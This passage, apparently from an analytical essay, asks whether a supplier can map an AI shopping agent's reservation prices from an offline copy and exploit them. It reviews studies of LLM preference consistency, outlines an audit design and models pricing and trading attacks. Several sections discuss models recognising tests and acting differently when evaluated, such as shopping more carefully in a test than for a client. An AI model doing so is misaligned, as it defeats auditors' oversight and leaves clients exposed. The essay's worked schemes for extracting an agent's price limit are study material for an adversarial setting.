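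The number of instruments needed is much less certain than the share. The 0.0279 has a standard error of about 0.016 by the usual formula for variances estimated this way. A G of 0.80 would take 24 instruments if the true figure were one standard error higher and 88 if it were one standard error lower. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the theory to the safety scores of five models and obtained a similarly uncertain G of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

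Hung's five instruments also amount to about three separate measures. Forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99 across the outcomes, and the two points games at 0.86. Forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the game that used numbers and at −0.29 with the one that used words, though Hung concedes that an error in the direction of the verbal scale could explain the negative figure. Similarly, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), direct questions and scenarios about the same traits produced unrelated orderings. Agreement among five versions of the same kind of question can therefore disappear when a different kind is used.

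Hung calculated a separate coefficient for each outcome, and some were above the average. The highest was 0.89, for whether a model would keep or give up human oversight, followed by 0.77 for accepting criticism and 0.75 for the properties of a successor model. Four outcomes, including the deletion of the model's weights, scored zero. Because G measures differences between models, a low coefficient can mean either that the instruments disagree or that the models barely differ. If five models all dislike an outcome equally, G will be low even when every instrument agrees. The instruments did disagree about weight deletion, which had the largest instrument effect of any outcome.

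For the same reason, G covers less than the supplier needs to know. The supplier is dealing with one agent and needs that agent's whole preference ordering, including the part it shares with other models. The shared part (0.1883) therefore counts as signal, and an instrument's effect on all models alike (0.3124) counts as error. On this basis, Hung's components give a coefficient of 0.21 with one instrument and one repeat, and 0.65 with five of each. Reaching 0.80 takes about 11 instruments.

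But averaging over instruments has the same limit as averaging over guessed system prompts, because the live transaction is more like one new instrument than an average of many. By the same components, a perfect average over unlimited instruments would correlate at only about 0.55 with the model's noise-free ordering under one new instrument. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) give an example of a misleading average in *Do large language models rank moral values?* Five models judged which of two moral violations was worse, in 12 sets of questions that varied the severity of the violations and the order of the options. Averaged over the 12 sets, four of the models had a consistent ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the individual sets.

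### Instruments that measure prices

Nobody has repeated Hung's design with products and prices, and preferences about products may be steadier than preferences about shutdown. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) provides the best evidence that they are. It had 28 models choose between rooms in 179 real New York hotels and calculated what each would pay, at $250 a night, for one extra point of guest rating out of ten. Six models then repeated the test in four other formats: structured data, price listed first, a mild client persona, and written reasoning before the answer.

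The ranking of the models by willingness to pay stayed similar, with correlations of at least 0.89 in the three formats that kept a one-letter answer and at least 0.60 with reasoning, but the dollar amounts changed. The persona raised Gemma 2 9B's figure from $70 to $215, and reasoning lowered Phi-4 Mini's from $1,020 to $147. Utilities fitted to choices between two hotels predicted the choice among five hotels 42% to 52% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. All of these formats use a choice between hotels, so they don't test whether the ranking would hold for a different kind of question.

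*Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) compared two ways of asking models how much tax a household should accept to improve water quality. In one, models advised the household whether to vote for the tax at ten levels from $20 to $3,000 a year. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes every time, even at $3,000. In an earlier round, models named the highest tax the household should accept, and Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although the stated income was higher. GPT-4o mini gave conflicting answers in the same way. Letting the model reason before naming a figure multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

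The researchers did not swap the order of the yes and no options, so a tendency to say yes may explain part of the conflict. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra voted yes less often as the tax rose, as a careful adviser would. Neither model was included in the open-ended round, so whether their answers agree across formats is untested.

### Whether one set of dollar values fits

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk et al., 2026) turned this kind of comparison into a formal test. Each model received a short description of a client's priorities and answered two types of question. For item questions, the model gave the most the client would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. For offer questions, it saw two items with their prices and gave the change in the second price that would make the client indifferent between the two.

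The test assumes that an offer is worth the item's dollar value minus its price. Suppose a model answers that the client would pay $600 for machine A and $450 for machine B. If A costs $500 and B costs $400, A's surplus is $100 and B's is $50, so B would have to be $50 cheaper to match A. If the model instead answers that B would have to be $120 cheaper, no pair of values fits all three answers. The closest values are about $623 for A and $427 for B, which miss each answer by about $23.

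Ford and colleagues proceeded as follows.

1. They asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers.
2. They found the item values that came closest to all the averages together, and recorded the typical miss.
3. They simulated 2,000 datasets in which the fitted values were exactly right and the answers had the same scatter as the real ones, then refitted the values to each dataset and recorded its typical miss.
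4. They rejected consistency if at most 0.56% of the simulated misses were as large as the real one. This strict threshold allows for nine tests on each model, one for each combination of three product types and three client descriptions.

Six models answered in late July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B failed all nine tests, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four. Qwen seems to have failed fewer because its answers were noisier, not because they were more consistent. Qwen passed a test on apartments with a typical miss of 2.9% of the average price, while Claude Opus 4.8 failed one with a miss of 1.2%.

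The misses were between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, which a seller might tolerate, but between 19% and 45% for hotels. The hotel test used only three rooms, rated 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars, at prices from $100 to $1,000, so its offers were more extreme than most real ones. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, its answers to the item questions and the offer question clearly favoured opposite offers. So switching between the two kinds of question usually didn't change which offer the model preferred, but it often changed the dollar gap between them.

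Adding up a model's answers to small comparisons did not reproduce its direct answer to a large one. Ford and colleagues split four large changes, such as a much longer flight, into steps and added the model's answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the total differed from the direct answer by 8% of the price with two steps and 36% with 16. The difference was also larger with 16 steps than with two for the other five models, though four examples are too few to establish a rule.

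The test rules out spending limits and uses one wording for each type of question. It also includes no human answers for comparison, and people's stated prices are inconsistent too.

### Refusals and neutral answers

The missing answers that removed three models from Hung's analysis depended on the model and the question. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave a usable answer to every one. The direct question about exchange rates, which is the closest of the five instruments to a price question, got usable answers 71.9% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the points game with verbal costs. Claude answered exactly zero to every exchange-rate item Hung could score. The 87.6% therefore describes models that answer readily, and a map built only from usable answers has the same bias.

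In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of letting a model decline to choose. They compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 written dilemmas. Some versions of the questions forced a choice between two options, and others also allowed "equal" and "it depends". The researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

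When the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, models gave them between 48% and 100% of the time, and the remaining answers matched the forced choices in the dilemmas much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained. So whether a model appears to act on its stated values can depend on whether it may give a neutral answer. Putting a model's stated ranking into its system prompt did not reliably make its choices match that ranking, and made the match worse for the Claude models.

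Dropping neutral answers is reasonable in a study of strong preferences, but it removes answers near the reservation price, which are the most useful for mapping prices. Suppose that at $600 a copy accepts 45 times out of 100, declines 35 times, and answers "it depends" or refuses to answer 20 times. Leaving out those 20 gives an acceptance rate of 56%, which suggests a reservation price above $600. If the live agent had to decide, the rate could be between 45% and 65%. If it could leave without buying, it would do so in many of the 20 cases.

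### A minimum design for a map of prices

These results suggest the following minimum for anyone who builds a map of prices or has to judge one.

1. List what could vary in the live transaction, such as system prompts, page layouts and data formats, and run a small pilot across it to see what moves the price most. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends such a pilot before deciding how to divide a budget of queries.
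2. Use at least three different instruments: a yes-or-no question at a stated price, a choice between two priced offers, and an open question about the highest acceptable price. With only two, a disagreement doesn't show which one is out of line.
3. Ask every instrument in several wordings and both option orders, including the order of "yes" and "no", with at least two repeats of each. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, had one score per combination and so could not separate the interaction of all its factors from noise.
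4. Raise the price until acceptance falls well below half. If the copy still accepts at the top price, report the reservation price as "above" that figure.
5. Before fitting anything, check that acceptance falls as the price rises and that the model doesn't simply pick one position. Kireyev excluded any model that chose the first option more than 85% or less than 15% of the time, which removed five of the 28.
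6. Count refusals, neutral answers and unreadable answers separately, and report the range of acceptance rates they allow.
7. Test whether one dollar value per product fits all the instruments, and report the typical miss in dollars.
8. Analyse prices in dollars or their logarithms, without standardising them. G ignores differences in overall level, so a map with every price 30% too high could still score well. The index of dependability, a companion to G, counts such differences as error.
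9. Report the price from each instrument as well as the average, and check how well the other instruments predict each one.

The supplier can feasibly do this. For one coffee machine, each of the two choice instruments requires 320 questions (8 prices × 4 wordings × 2 orders × 5 repeats), and the open question adds about 40. Repeating all of these under five plausible system prompts brings the total to about 3,400.

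Suppose the three instruments give reservation prices of $500, $600 and $800. Their average on a logarithmic scale is about $620, and their spread implies that a fourth instrument would probably give a price between about $470 and $820. Three values give only a rough estimate of that spread, but repeating each measurement ten times as often would hardly narrow the range.

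## Testing an offline map against choices that have consequences

The supplier now has three reservation prices for one coffee machine, averaging about $620, all from questioning a copy of the client's agent. Even if the three had agreed exactly, they would show only that the copy answers consistently. To find out whether the agent itself will pay $620, someone has to predict what it will do and then watch it.

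### Predicting before watching

An auditor who works with the client can test the real agent by running it with its real instructions and a budget it can spend.

1. Freeze the map. Store the fitted utilities, the model version and the formula that turns utilities into a chance of purchase. Any later adjustment makes a new map, which needs a new test.
2. List the live contexts, meaning the system prompts, page layouts, rival offers and prices that the agent may meet.
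3. Hold out whole contexts. If the supplier tuned its map on three purchasing prompts, the test should use others. Holding out random questions leaves near-copies of each test question in the data behind the map. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, an October 2026 study of games, guards against this by keeping every repeat and every round of a scenario on the same side of the split.
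4. Record the predictions before the agent runs. Each one is a probability of purchase at a stated price in a stated context, and the record should include the price that the map recommends.
5. Run the agent and write down what it does, including refusals and abandoned purchases.
6. Score the predictions.
7. Score some simple rivals on the same choices, such as "takes the cheapest" and "takes the first listed". A map that can't beat them has told the supplier nothing it didn't already know.

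No single score is enough to test the map. Accuracy is the share of choices in which the agent did what the map rated more likely. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the map is well calibrated, about 70% of the offers it gives a 70% chance of sale end in a sale. The negative log-likelihood is the sum of −ln p over all choices, where p is the probability the map gave to what the agent did. A choice given 60% adds 0.5 and a choice given 1% adds 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate the total. Money lost is the profit at the best price in the live data minus the profit at the price the map recommended.

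### A map that is right about most offers

The numbers in this example are invented. The coffee machine costs the supplier $400 and appears on a page beside a rival's similar machine, priced at $550. The auditor makes 200 offers at five prices and lists the supplier's machine first in half of them.

| Supplier's price | Offers | Map's chance of a sale | Sales when listed first | Sales when listed second | Share sold |
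|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 70 | 99% | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 100% |
| $500 | 20 | 80% | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 70% |
| $600 | 20 | 65% | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| $700 | 20 | 40% | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5% |
| $2,000 | 70 | 1% | 0 of 35 | 0 of 35 | 0% |

The map correctly predicts 178 of the 200 choices (89%), but 140 of the 200 are offers at $100 and $2,000, where the choice was easy to guess without the map. It is right on 38 of the other 60 (63%), which are offers at the three middle prices. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies is 9 percentage points over the whole test and 28 points over the middle prices.

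Based on the map, the supplier should charge $600, for an expected profit of 0.65 × $200 = $130 per offer. But the agent accepts only a quarter of offers at that price, so the actual profit is $50 per offer. A price of $500 would have earned $70.

| Rule | Right, all 200 offers | Right, 60 close offers | Price it recommends | Real profit per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The map | 89% | 63% | $600 | $50 |
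| Takes the cheapest | 94% | 80% | $500 | $70 |
| Takes the first listed | 53% | 60% | $2,000 | $0 |

A rule that needs no questions beats the map in every column. On the close offers, where position matters most, the rule "takes the first listed" does nearly as well as the map.

The map's error at $600 is too large to be chance, since the gap between 65% and 25% is nearly four standard errors. However, the $20 difference in profit between $500 and $600 is smaller than its standard error of about $22, and the auditor would need roughly 100 offers at each price to be reasonably sure which is more profitable. The 140 offers at the extremes raised the accuracy figure but taught the auditor almost nothing, so the auditor should have made them at middle prices instead.

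### Three reasons for a miss

When the live agent's choices differ from the map, the cause may be context, since the copy answered bare questions while the agent had a job, a client and product pages. The copy may also have answered differently because the question was hypothetical, or the model may have recognised a test and behaved as it does in tests. Each cause needs a different remedy, and an auditor can separate them by changing one thing at a time.

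Suppose, again with invented figures, that the copy's reservation price is $620 when the auditor asks bare questions. The price falls to $540 when the auditor gives the copy the client's full instructions and the real product pages but tells it that no order will be placed. It falls again to $500 when the copy has a working purchase tool and nothing marks the choice as an exercise. Missing context then accounts for $80 of the $120 error, and the hypothetical wording for $40. Finally, the auditor keeps the purchase tool but makes the shop look staged, with placeholder names and an unusually tidy catalogue. If the price rises to $560, recognising a test raises it by $60.

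Whether or not a language model cares about money, a consequence can influence its choice only by leaving some trace in the text and images it receives. If an offline copy got the same input as the live agent, with the same version and settings, it would choose with the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences between servers. The effects of calling a choice hypothetical and of the model recognising a test therefore both come from cues in the input. In the first case the prompt states that nothing is at stake, and in the second the model infers it. An auditor can therefore test in a sandbox, provided that it looks like the real shop all the way through the purchase. The live agent also receives new information as it shops, such as a notice that stock has run out or a payment has failed, and a copy that never receives it can diverge from the live agent after the first step.

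### From stated principles to enacted choices

Studies comparing what models say with what they do have mostly varied the context, the kind of behaviour, or both. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) varied the context. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and asked each in ten paraphrases. They then gave the same models specific scenarios that changed one factor at a time, and compared how often the models followed a principle in the scenarios with how often they had endorsed it in general.

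The two shares differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The differences ranged from 6 to 100 points for GPT-4.1 and from 0 to 91 for Gemini. The comparison left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on about 84% of the general questions.

Some of that difference isn't inconsistency. GPT-4.1 endorsed sacrificing one life to save five, and it had a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five pedestrians, but not into two. Gu and colleagues count the last answer as a deviation from the principle, although the general question was only about sacrificing one. GPT-4.1 also agreed that employees should be paid according to their contribution. In the matching scenario, it had to explain why somebody who had contributed 5% less wanted equal bonuses. It blamed self-interest when that person was a colleague and gave a fairness argument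 when it was "you". Those answers concern people's motives rather than how they should be paid. With ten answers per general question, each endorsement rate also has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

The safest reading is that a model's answer to a general question, such as whether reliability matters more than price, poorly predicts its choice between two particular machines. The self-reported costs in the medical study by Yamin and colleagues also poorly predicted specific choices.

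*AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026) points out that both halves of Gu and colleagues' comparison were hypothetical. In its own experiments, 20 models from ten providers each picked one of two tasks on the first line of a reply and then had to do it. In one experiment, the options were two versions of the same job, one exactly twice the size of the other. Three kinds of job were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Each model made 900 of these choices. In the other experiments, the models chose which of two questions to answer or which of two professional assignments to start.

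The models had clear preferences when their choices had consequences. They generally took the short version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, even at equal output length, and the difference was larger for more capable models. The gap between the most and least popular kinds of question was typically over 600 Elo points, which means the most popular kind would be chosen over the least popular about 97% of the time. All 20 models tended to avoid requests for product recommendations. This shows that they would rather answer something else, but not which product a purchasing agent would recommend.

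Some models still showed position bias when they had to do the work. Six of the 20 had a bias strong enough to pick one position at least 76% of the time between equally attractive questions, and seven had a bias that strong on the professional assignments. More capable models tended to make fewer circular choices, but with those seven models excluded, this tendency was no longer statistically detectable on the assignments, though it remained on the questions.

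The experiment can't show how much it matters that the models had to do the task they chose, because they did not also choose between the same tasks hypothetically. The stakes also differed from those of a purchase. A model that picked the short list had less sorting to do, whereas a purchasing agent spends somebody else's money and has no more work to do if it overpays.

### Preferred outcomes as a reason to try harder

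*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) tested whether a model's preference map predicts its effort. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of lives of one nationality or another. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. It wrote two versions of each piece, one for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three judge models, which didn't see the outcomes, picked the better version.

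| What differed between the two versions | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a great effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" in the description of the writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure has a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the advantage of a preferred outcome is at most about four points, compared with 27 points for a plain instruction to try harder. This advantage also didn't grow with the gap between the two fitted utilities. The other rows show that the models could produce better and worse work and that the judges could detect the difference. The low figure for harmful outcomes shows that the models responded to the line about the sponsor.

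This is strong evidence against treating fitted utilities as motives. It is weaker evidence against the supplier's map, because the map is built from choices between options and a purchase is also a choice between options. A model can reliably pick the quieter machine without writing a better essay to obtain it. According to the summary in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that models' donation advice and refusals lined up with their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or null. This fits the distinction, since advising someone where to donate is much closer to buying a coffee machine than writing an essay is.

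### Whether the model takes the choice seriously

A model that suspects it is being tested might give the answers it thinks testers want. *AI Revealed Preferences* acknowledges that recent models often recognise evaluations and that this could have influenced its results, but it gives two reasons to worry less about this than usual. The models had to work on the tasks they chose, so their choices had consequences whether or not they suspected a test. It is also far from obvious what the "right" answer to most of the choices would be.

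The second reason is a good one for choices between metaphors and acronyms, but not for shopping. A model that detects a shopping test can identify the good answers, such as taking the cheaper of two identical products, staying within the budget and ignoring the best-seller badge. It could then shop more carefully in the test than it does for a client. The first reason depends on whether the models expected to do the work. They had grounds to, since they began it in the same reply, although on the professional assignments the researchers cut them off after 300 tokens without warning.

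The imaginary competition is more exposed to this problem. Its models reacted to harmful outcomes, but a model can react to a sentence about bioweapons without believing that any money will change hands. If the models took every sponsor to be fictional, we should expect a null result for preferred outcomes, and we could learn little from it about a setting that looked real.

For the supplier, a mock purchase is useful only to the extent that the model doesn't recognise it as a test. The auditor's staged shop in the earlier example gives one estimate of how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. Reading the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests gives another, though a model can adjust its behaviour without saying so.

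### Predicting games from questionnaires

Among published work, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* comes closest to the full transfer test. It fits a model of preferences to one set of answers, freezes it, and predicts choices in a different setting. Three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, first completed 15 choice instruments, most of them taken from research on human subjects. For example, they divided money with another person or chose between payments and environmental benefits at a series of prices.

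The same models then played three games of up to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule appeared in the prompt. In the public goods game, each player received 10 tokens a round and decided how many to contribute to a common pot. Each contributed token returned less than one token to the giver but more than one to the two players together. In the second game, the players had to contribute enough to reduce the risk of a shared loss, and in the third they drew on a resource that could run out.

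The fitted utility has weights for material payoffs, inequality and the environment. Its most important parameter here is altruism, the share of the material weight that falls on the partner's payoff. For example, if a contributed token returns 0.5 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner, the giver loses 0.5 on each token. Ignoring the other terms, with an altruism of 0.5 the giver's utility changes by 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.15 per token, so it should contribute everything. With an altruism of zero, the change is −0.5 and it should contribute nothing.

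Estimated altruism was about 0.5 for all three models when measured with the instruments, but close to zero in the games. When the researchers used the instrument fits to predict the last round of each game, the models ended up with more for themselves than predicted in all nine combinations of model and game. The gap was widest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where the predicted split was fairly even but the models kept most of the money. Poor planning can't explain these gaps, because nothing comes after the last round.

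The difference between real and hypothetical stakes can't explain the mismatch either, since the tokens were equally imaginary in both settings, so it has to come from the context or the form of the question. Making a questionnaire's stakes more realistic while leaving its form alone is therefore unlikely to fix an offline map.

The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers gave the models personas with stated priorities, such as caring only about one's own payoff. The preferences inferred from both settings then followed the instructions, with a correlation between intended and inferred weights of 0.83 for the instruments and between 0.87 and 0.92 for the games. The many personas with extreme priorities raised these correlations, and the exact weights could still be far off. For personas told to care only about material payoffs, the inferred weight averaged 0.98 in the games and 0.63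 in the instruments. For those told to care only about the environment, it was 0.98 in the shared-loss game and 0.42 in the resource game.

Fits from one game predicted another game better. The benchmark was a player that knew the persona's instructions and always made the best move for them. A fit transferred from another game usually matched or beat this benchmark's accuracy without using the instructions. It also did far better on likelihood, but that is a weak test because the benchmark gives almost no probability to second-best moves. Fits from the shared-loss game transferred best, predicting each of the other two games better than fits from the remaining game did.

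One transfer between games also shows why monetary forecasts should be scored separately. Fits from the resource game gave better probabilities for moves in the public goods game than the rival did, but they forecast the resulting payoffs and environmental effects less accurately than the rival for all three models.

The results suggest that the supplier should build the map from mock purchases and negotiations that resemble the live ones, and use one-letter questions only for a first ranking. The evidence comes from three mid-sized models, one description of each game, and partners that followed a published rule. The advice might not hold with a human salesperson or another agent that adapts.

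### Agents that traded real goods

No published study appears to have frozen an offline map of an agent and scored it against purchases that the agent made with real money. The most useful field evidence comes from a developer, Anthropic. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week marketplace where Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each participant about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices, and the answers went into the system prompt of that person's agent. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office's messaging system without consulting anybody. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees handed over the goods.

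Anthropic ran the marketplace four times in parallel with the same people and items, but only one run counted. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in that run and one other. In the remaining two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Anthropic estimates that, for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so switching models changed prices by roughly an eighth. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 in one run and $38 in another, with a different model representing the seller. An outsider who mapped the preferences of the wrong Claude model would have made errors of this kind.

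The style of the instructions mattered less than the numbers in them. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for those higher asking prices, the effect of the aggressive instruction was not statistically significant. Buyers who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not pay less. An offline copy of an agent without the participant's prompt would have lacked those numbers.

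Participants did not reliably notice a bad result. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from the Opus run and 11 preferred those from the Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance. They also rated deals by the two models as equally fair. An auditor therefore can't use a client's satisfaction as evidence that an agent paid a sensible price.

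The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, and every agent was a version of Claude. Sellers had no offline copies of agents to question and little reason to exploit anybody. But the design has most of what a transfer test needs. The two all-Opus runs had the same instructions, goods and model, so the differences between their prices would show how much a live price varies by chance, and no map could be expected to have a smaller error than that. Anthropic used the four runs to compare models rather than to predict one run from another. Researchers repeating the experiment could fit a map to the three runs whose trades aren't carried out, write down a predicted price and chance of sale for every item, and score those predictions against the run whose trades are.

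## What an unreliable map costs an exploiter

Until someone runs such a test, anyone who sets prices from an offline map risks setting them wrong. A supplier who quotes $620 because an offline copy would have paid it loses the sale if the live agent stops at $500, and one who leaves a wide margin for error gives up some of what the agent would have paid. This suggests that an agent's sensitivity to context protects its client. By the same reasoning, a perfectly consistent agent would be easier to exploit, because a stranger could measure its limit in advance and charge exactly that much.

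How much protection this gives depends on the kind of exploitation. Two small models, both illustrations with invented numbers, show the difference.

### A single offer at a fixed price

Suppose a product costs the seller $60 and the map puts the agent's reservation price at $100, roughly the same proportions as the supplier's $400 and $620. The seller makes one offer, and the negotiation ends if the agent refuses. If the map is exactly right, the seller charges $100 and earns $40.

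Now let the live reservation price vary around $100 because of system prompts, tasks and product pages. Its logarithm follows a bell curve centred on ln 100 with spread s. At s = 0.1, about two thirds of live reservation prices lie between $90 and $111, and at s = 0.45 between $64 and $157. The seller's expected profit at a price p is

(p − 60) × [1 − Φ(ln(p/100)/s)]

where the bracket is the chance that the live reservation price is at least p. The table shows the price that earns the most at each spread, and what the client gains on average per offer. The client's gain depends on whether the live reservation price reflects what the product is worth to the client, or whether the product is always worth $100 and only the agent's limit moves.

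| Spread s | Best price | Chance of sale | Seller's profit | Client's gain, worth equals live limit | Client's gain, worth always $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 100% | $40.00 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1 | $91 | 83% | $25.60 | $10.30 | $7.40 |
| 0.3 | $99 | 51% | $20.00 | $15.10 | $0.50 |
| 0.45 | $112 | 40% | $20.80 | $19.20 | −$4.80 |

A small error in the map removes more than a third of the seller's profit, but much larger errors leave about half of it. The spread of 0.45 corresponds to a typical factor of 1.57, close to the 1.55 that Trhlik and colleagues found between writing tasks. Profit rises slightly in the last row because a wider spread around the same midpoint adds some agents with very high limits. If the average limit stayed at $100, profit at s = 0.45 would be about $16.60.

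The last column applies when context shifts the agent's limit for reasons unrelated to the client. Moderate unreliability then helps the client, because the seller lowers the price to be safe. Severe unreliability hurts the client, because the seller earns more by charging $112 and selling only to the agents whose limits happen to be too high. The client then overpays by $12 on every sale. The other 60% of offers end without a deal, although each trade would have created $40 of value.

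These figures assume that the seller knows how unreliable the map is. A seller who treats the map as exact and charges $100 loses half the sales at any spread and earns $20 per offer. That mistake costs $5.60 per offer at s = 0.1 and less than $1 at s = 0.45.

### A cycle of three trades

In the second model, an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. A trader could charge it a small fee for each swap and leave it with the item it started with. Chawla and colleagues found circular choices like these in open-weight models, although not in trades for money.

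Suppose each swap earns the trader $1, so a full cycle earns $3. If the agent refuses a swap along the way, the trader has to dispose of unwanted goods and loses $2 overall. If each predicted choice holds in the live transaction with probability q, independently of the others, the cycle completes with probability q³. The expected profit is

3q³ − 2(1 − q³) = 5q³ − 2

This comes to about $1.60 at q = 0.9 and −$0.30 at q = 0.7, and the trader breaks even near q = 0.74. A map that is right seven times out of ten therefore loses the trader money, but a seller making a single offer can still profit from a much less reliable map. Unreliability protects an agent most against schemes that need several correct predictions in a row.

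The result depends on the errors being independent. One line in a system prompt could instead make the whole map wrong or leave it all correct. The cycle would then complete with probability q, and at q = 0.7 the trader would earn $1.50 on average. If errors are independent but the trader loses nothing when the agent refuses the first swap, the expected profit becomes 5q³ − 2q, and the break-even value of q falls to about 0.63.

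### Errors that average out and errors that persist

A seller who deals with many agents can tolerate random errors in the map. Suppose 1,000 agents in the first model, with s = 0.1, each deviate from the map randomly and independently. At a price of $91, some will refuse and others would have paid more, but the seller's average profit per agent will almost always be within about $0.75 of $25.60.

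An unknown systematic shift, by contrast, can eliminate most of the seller's earnings. Suppose all 1,000 agents use the same shopping software, and its standing instructions lower every limit by 30%. The limits now centre on $70, so only about four agents buy at $91, and the seller earns about $135 in total instead of $25,600. Making more offers at that price doesn't help, because every offer contains the same error. Asking the offline copy more questions doesn't help either.

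However, a shift that makes every agent less willing to buy is easy to notice. If the map were right, three refusals in a row would happen about once in 200 attempts, so the seller would soon suspect that the price was too high. An upward shift is harder to spot, because the seller makes nearly every sale and only gradually learns that the acceptance rate is about 100%, not the 83% the map predicted.

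A seller with enough buyers can learn the right price without a map. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) describes the standard problem, in which the seller sees only whether each buyer accepts the posted price, not what the product is worth to them. One simple method tries a small grid of prices, about six for 10,000 buyers, and gradually favours those that earn the most. When buyers' valuations come from a fixed but unknown distribution, the revenue lost to learning grows with the square root of the number of buyers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the loss at roughly 100 buyers' worth of revenue after 10,000 buyers.

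That is about 1%, though the true figure depends on constants that the square root leaves out. For a large marketplace seller who charges everyone the same price, a map can save little more than this learning cost. The seller does have to experiment deliberately. A 1974 result described in the survey shows that a seller who always charges the price that currently looks best can get stuck at a bad one, because its sales provide no information about the alternatives. The loss is larger when an opponent chooses the valuations to frustrate the seller. It then grows as the two-thirds power of the number of customers, reaching roughly 460 customers' worth after 10,000. An agent whose limits changed unpredictably could therefore impose higher learning costs than one with a stable but unknown limit.

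The supplier, with one client, can't run thousands of trials, but it may be able to make a second offer. In the first model at s = 0.45, a seller who asks $142 and drops to $95 after a refusal earns about $29 on average, compared with $21 from the best single offer. Making three falling offers raises the average to about $34. This works only if the agent accepts the first price below its limit instead of holding out for a better one.

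Retrying also helps the trader in the second model if refusals are random. Making two attempts at each swap raises the chance of success from 70% to 91% and turns an expected loss of $0.30 into an expected profit of about $1.80. If the agent refuses because its live instructions have reversed the preference, a second attempt will fail too. An unreliable agent is therefore safest in a one-off transaction with a final price and instructions that nobody else shares.

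### What a shopping agent reveals in conversation

A seller may also learn an agent's valuation by talking to it. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested this with 720 conversations about wireless headphones. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role. The seller agent had five products priced from $49.99 to $399.99 and could not bring up budget unless the buyer did first. After at most four exchanges, another instance of the model read the transcript, without seeing the seller's price list, and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

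In half of the conversations, the buyer's instructions included a maximum budget and an order to keep it strictly confidential. Earlier studies such as *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also gave buyers a numerical budget. In the other half, the buyer received only a description of the client, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or an audiophile with an expensive system at home. The researchers assigned each description a dollar value, which the agents never saw.

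| Budget or assigned value | Average estimate, description only | Average estimate, confidential budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

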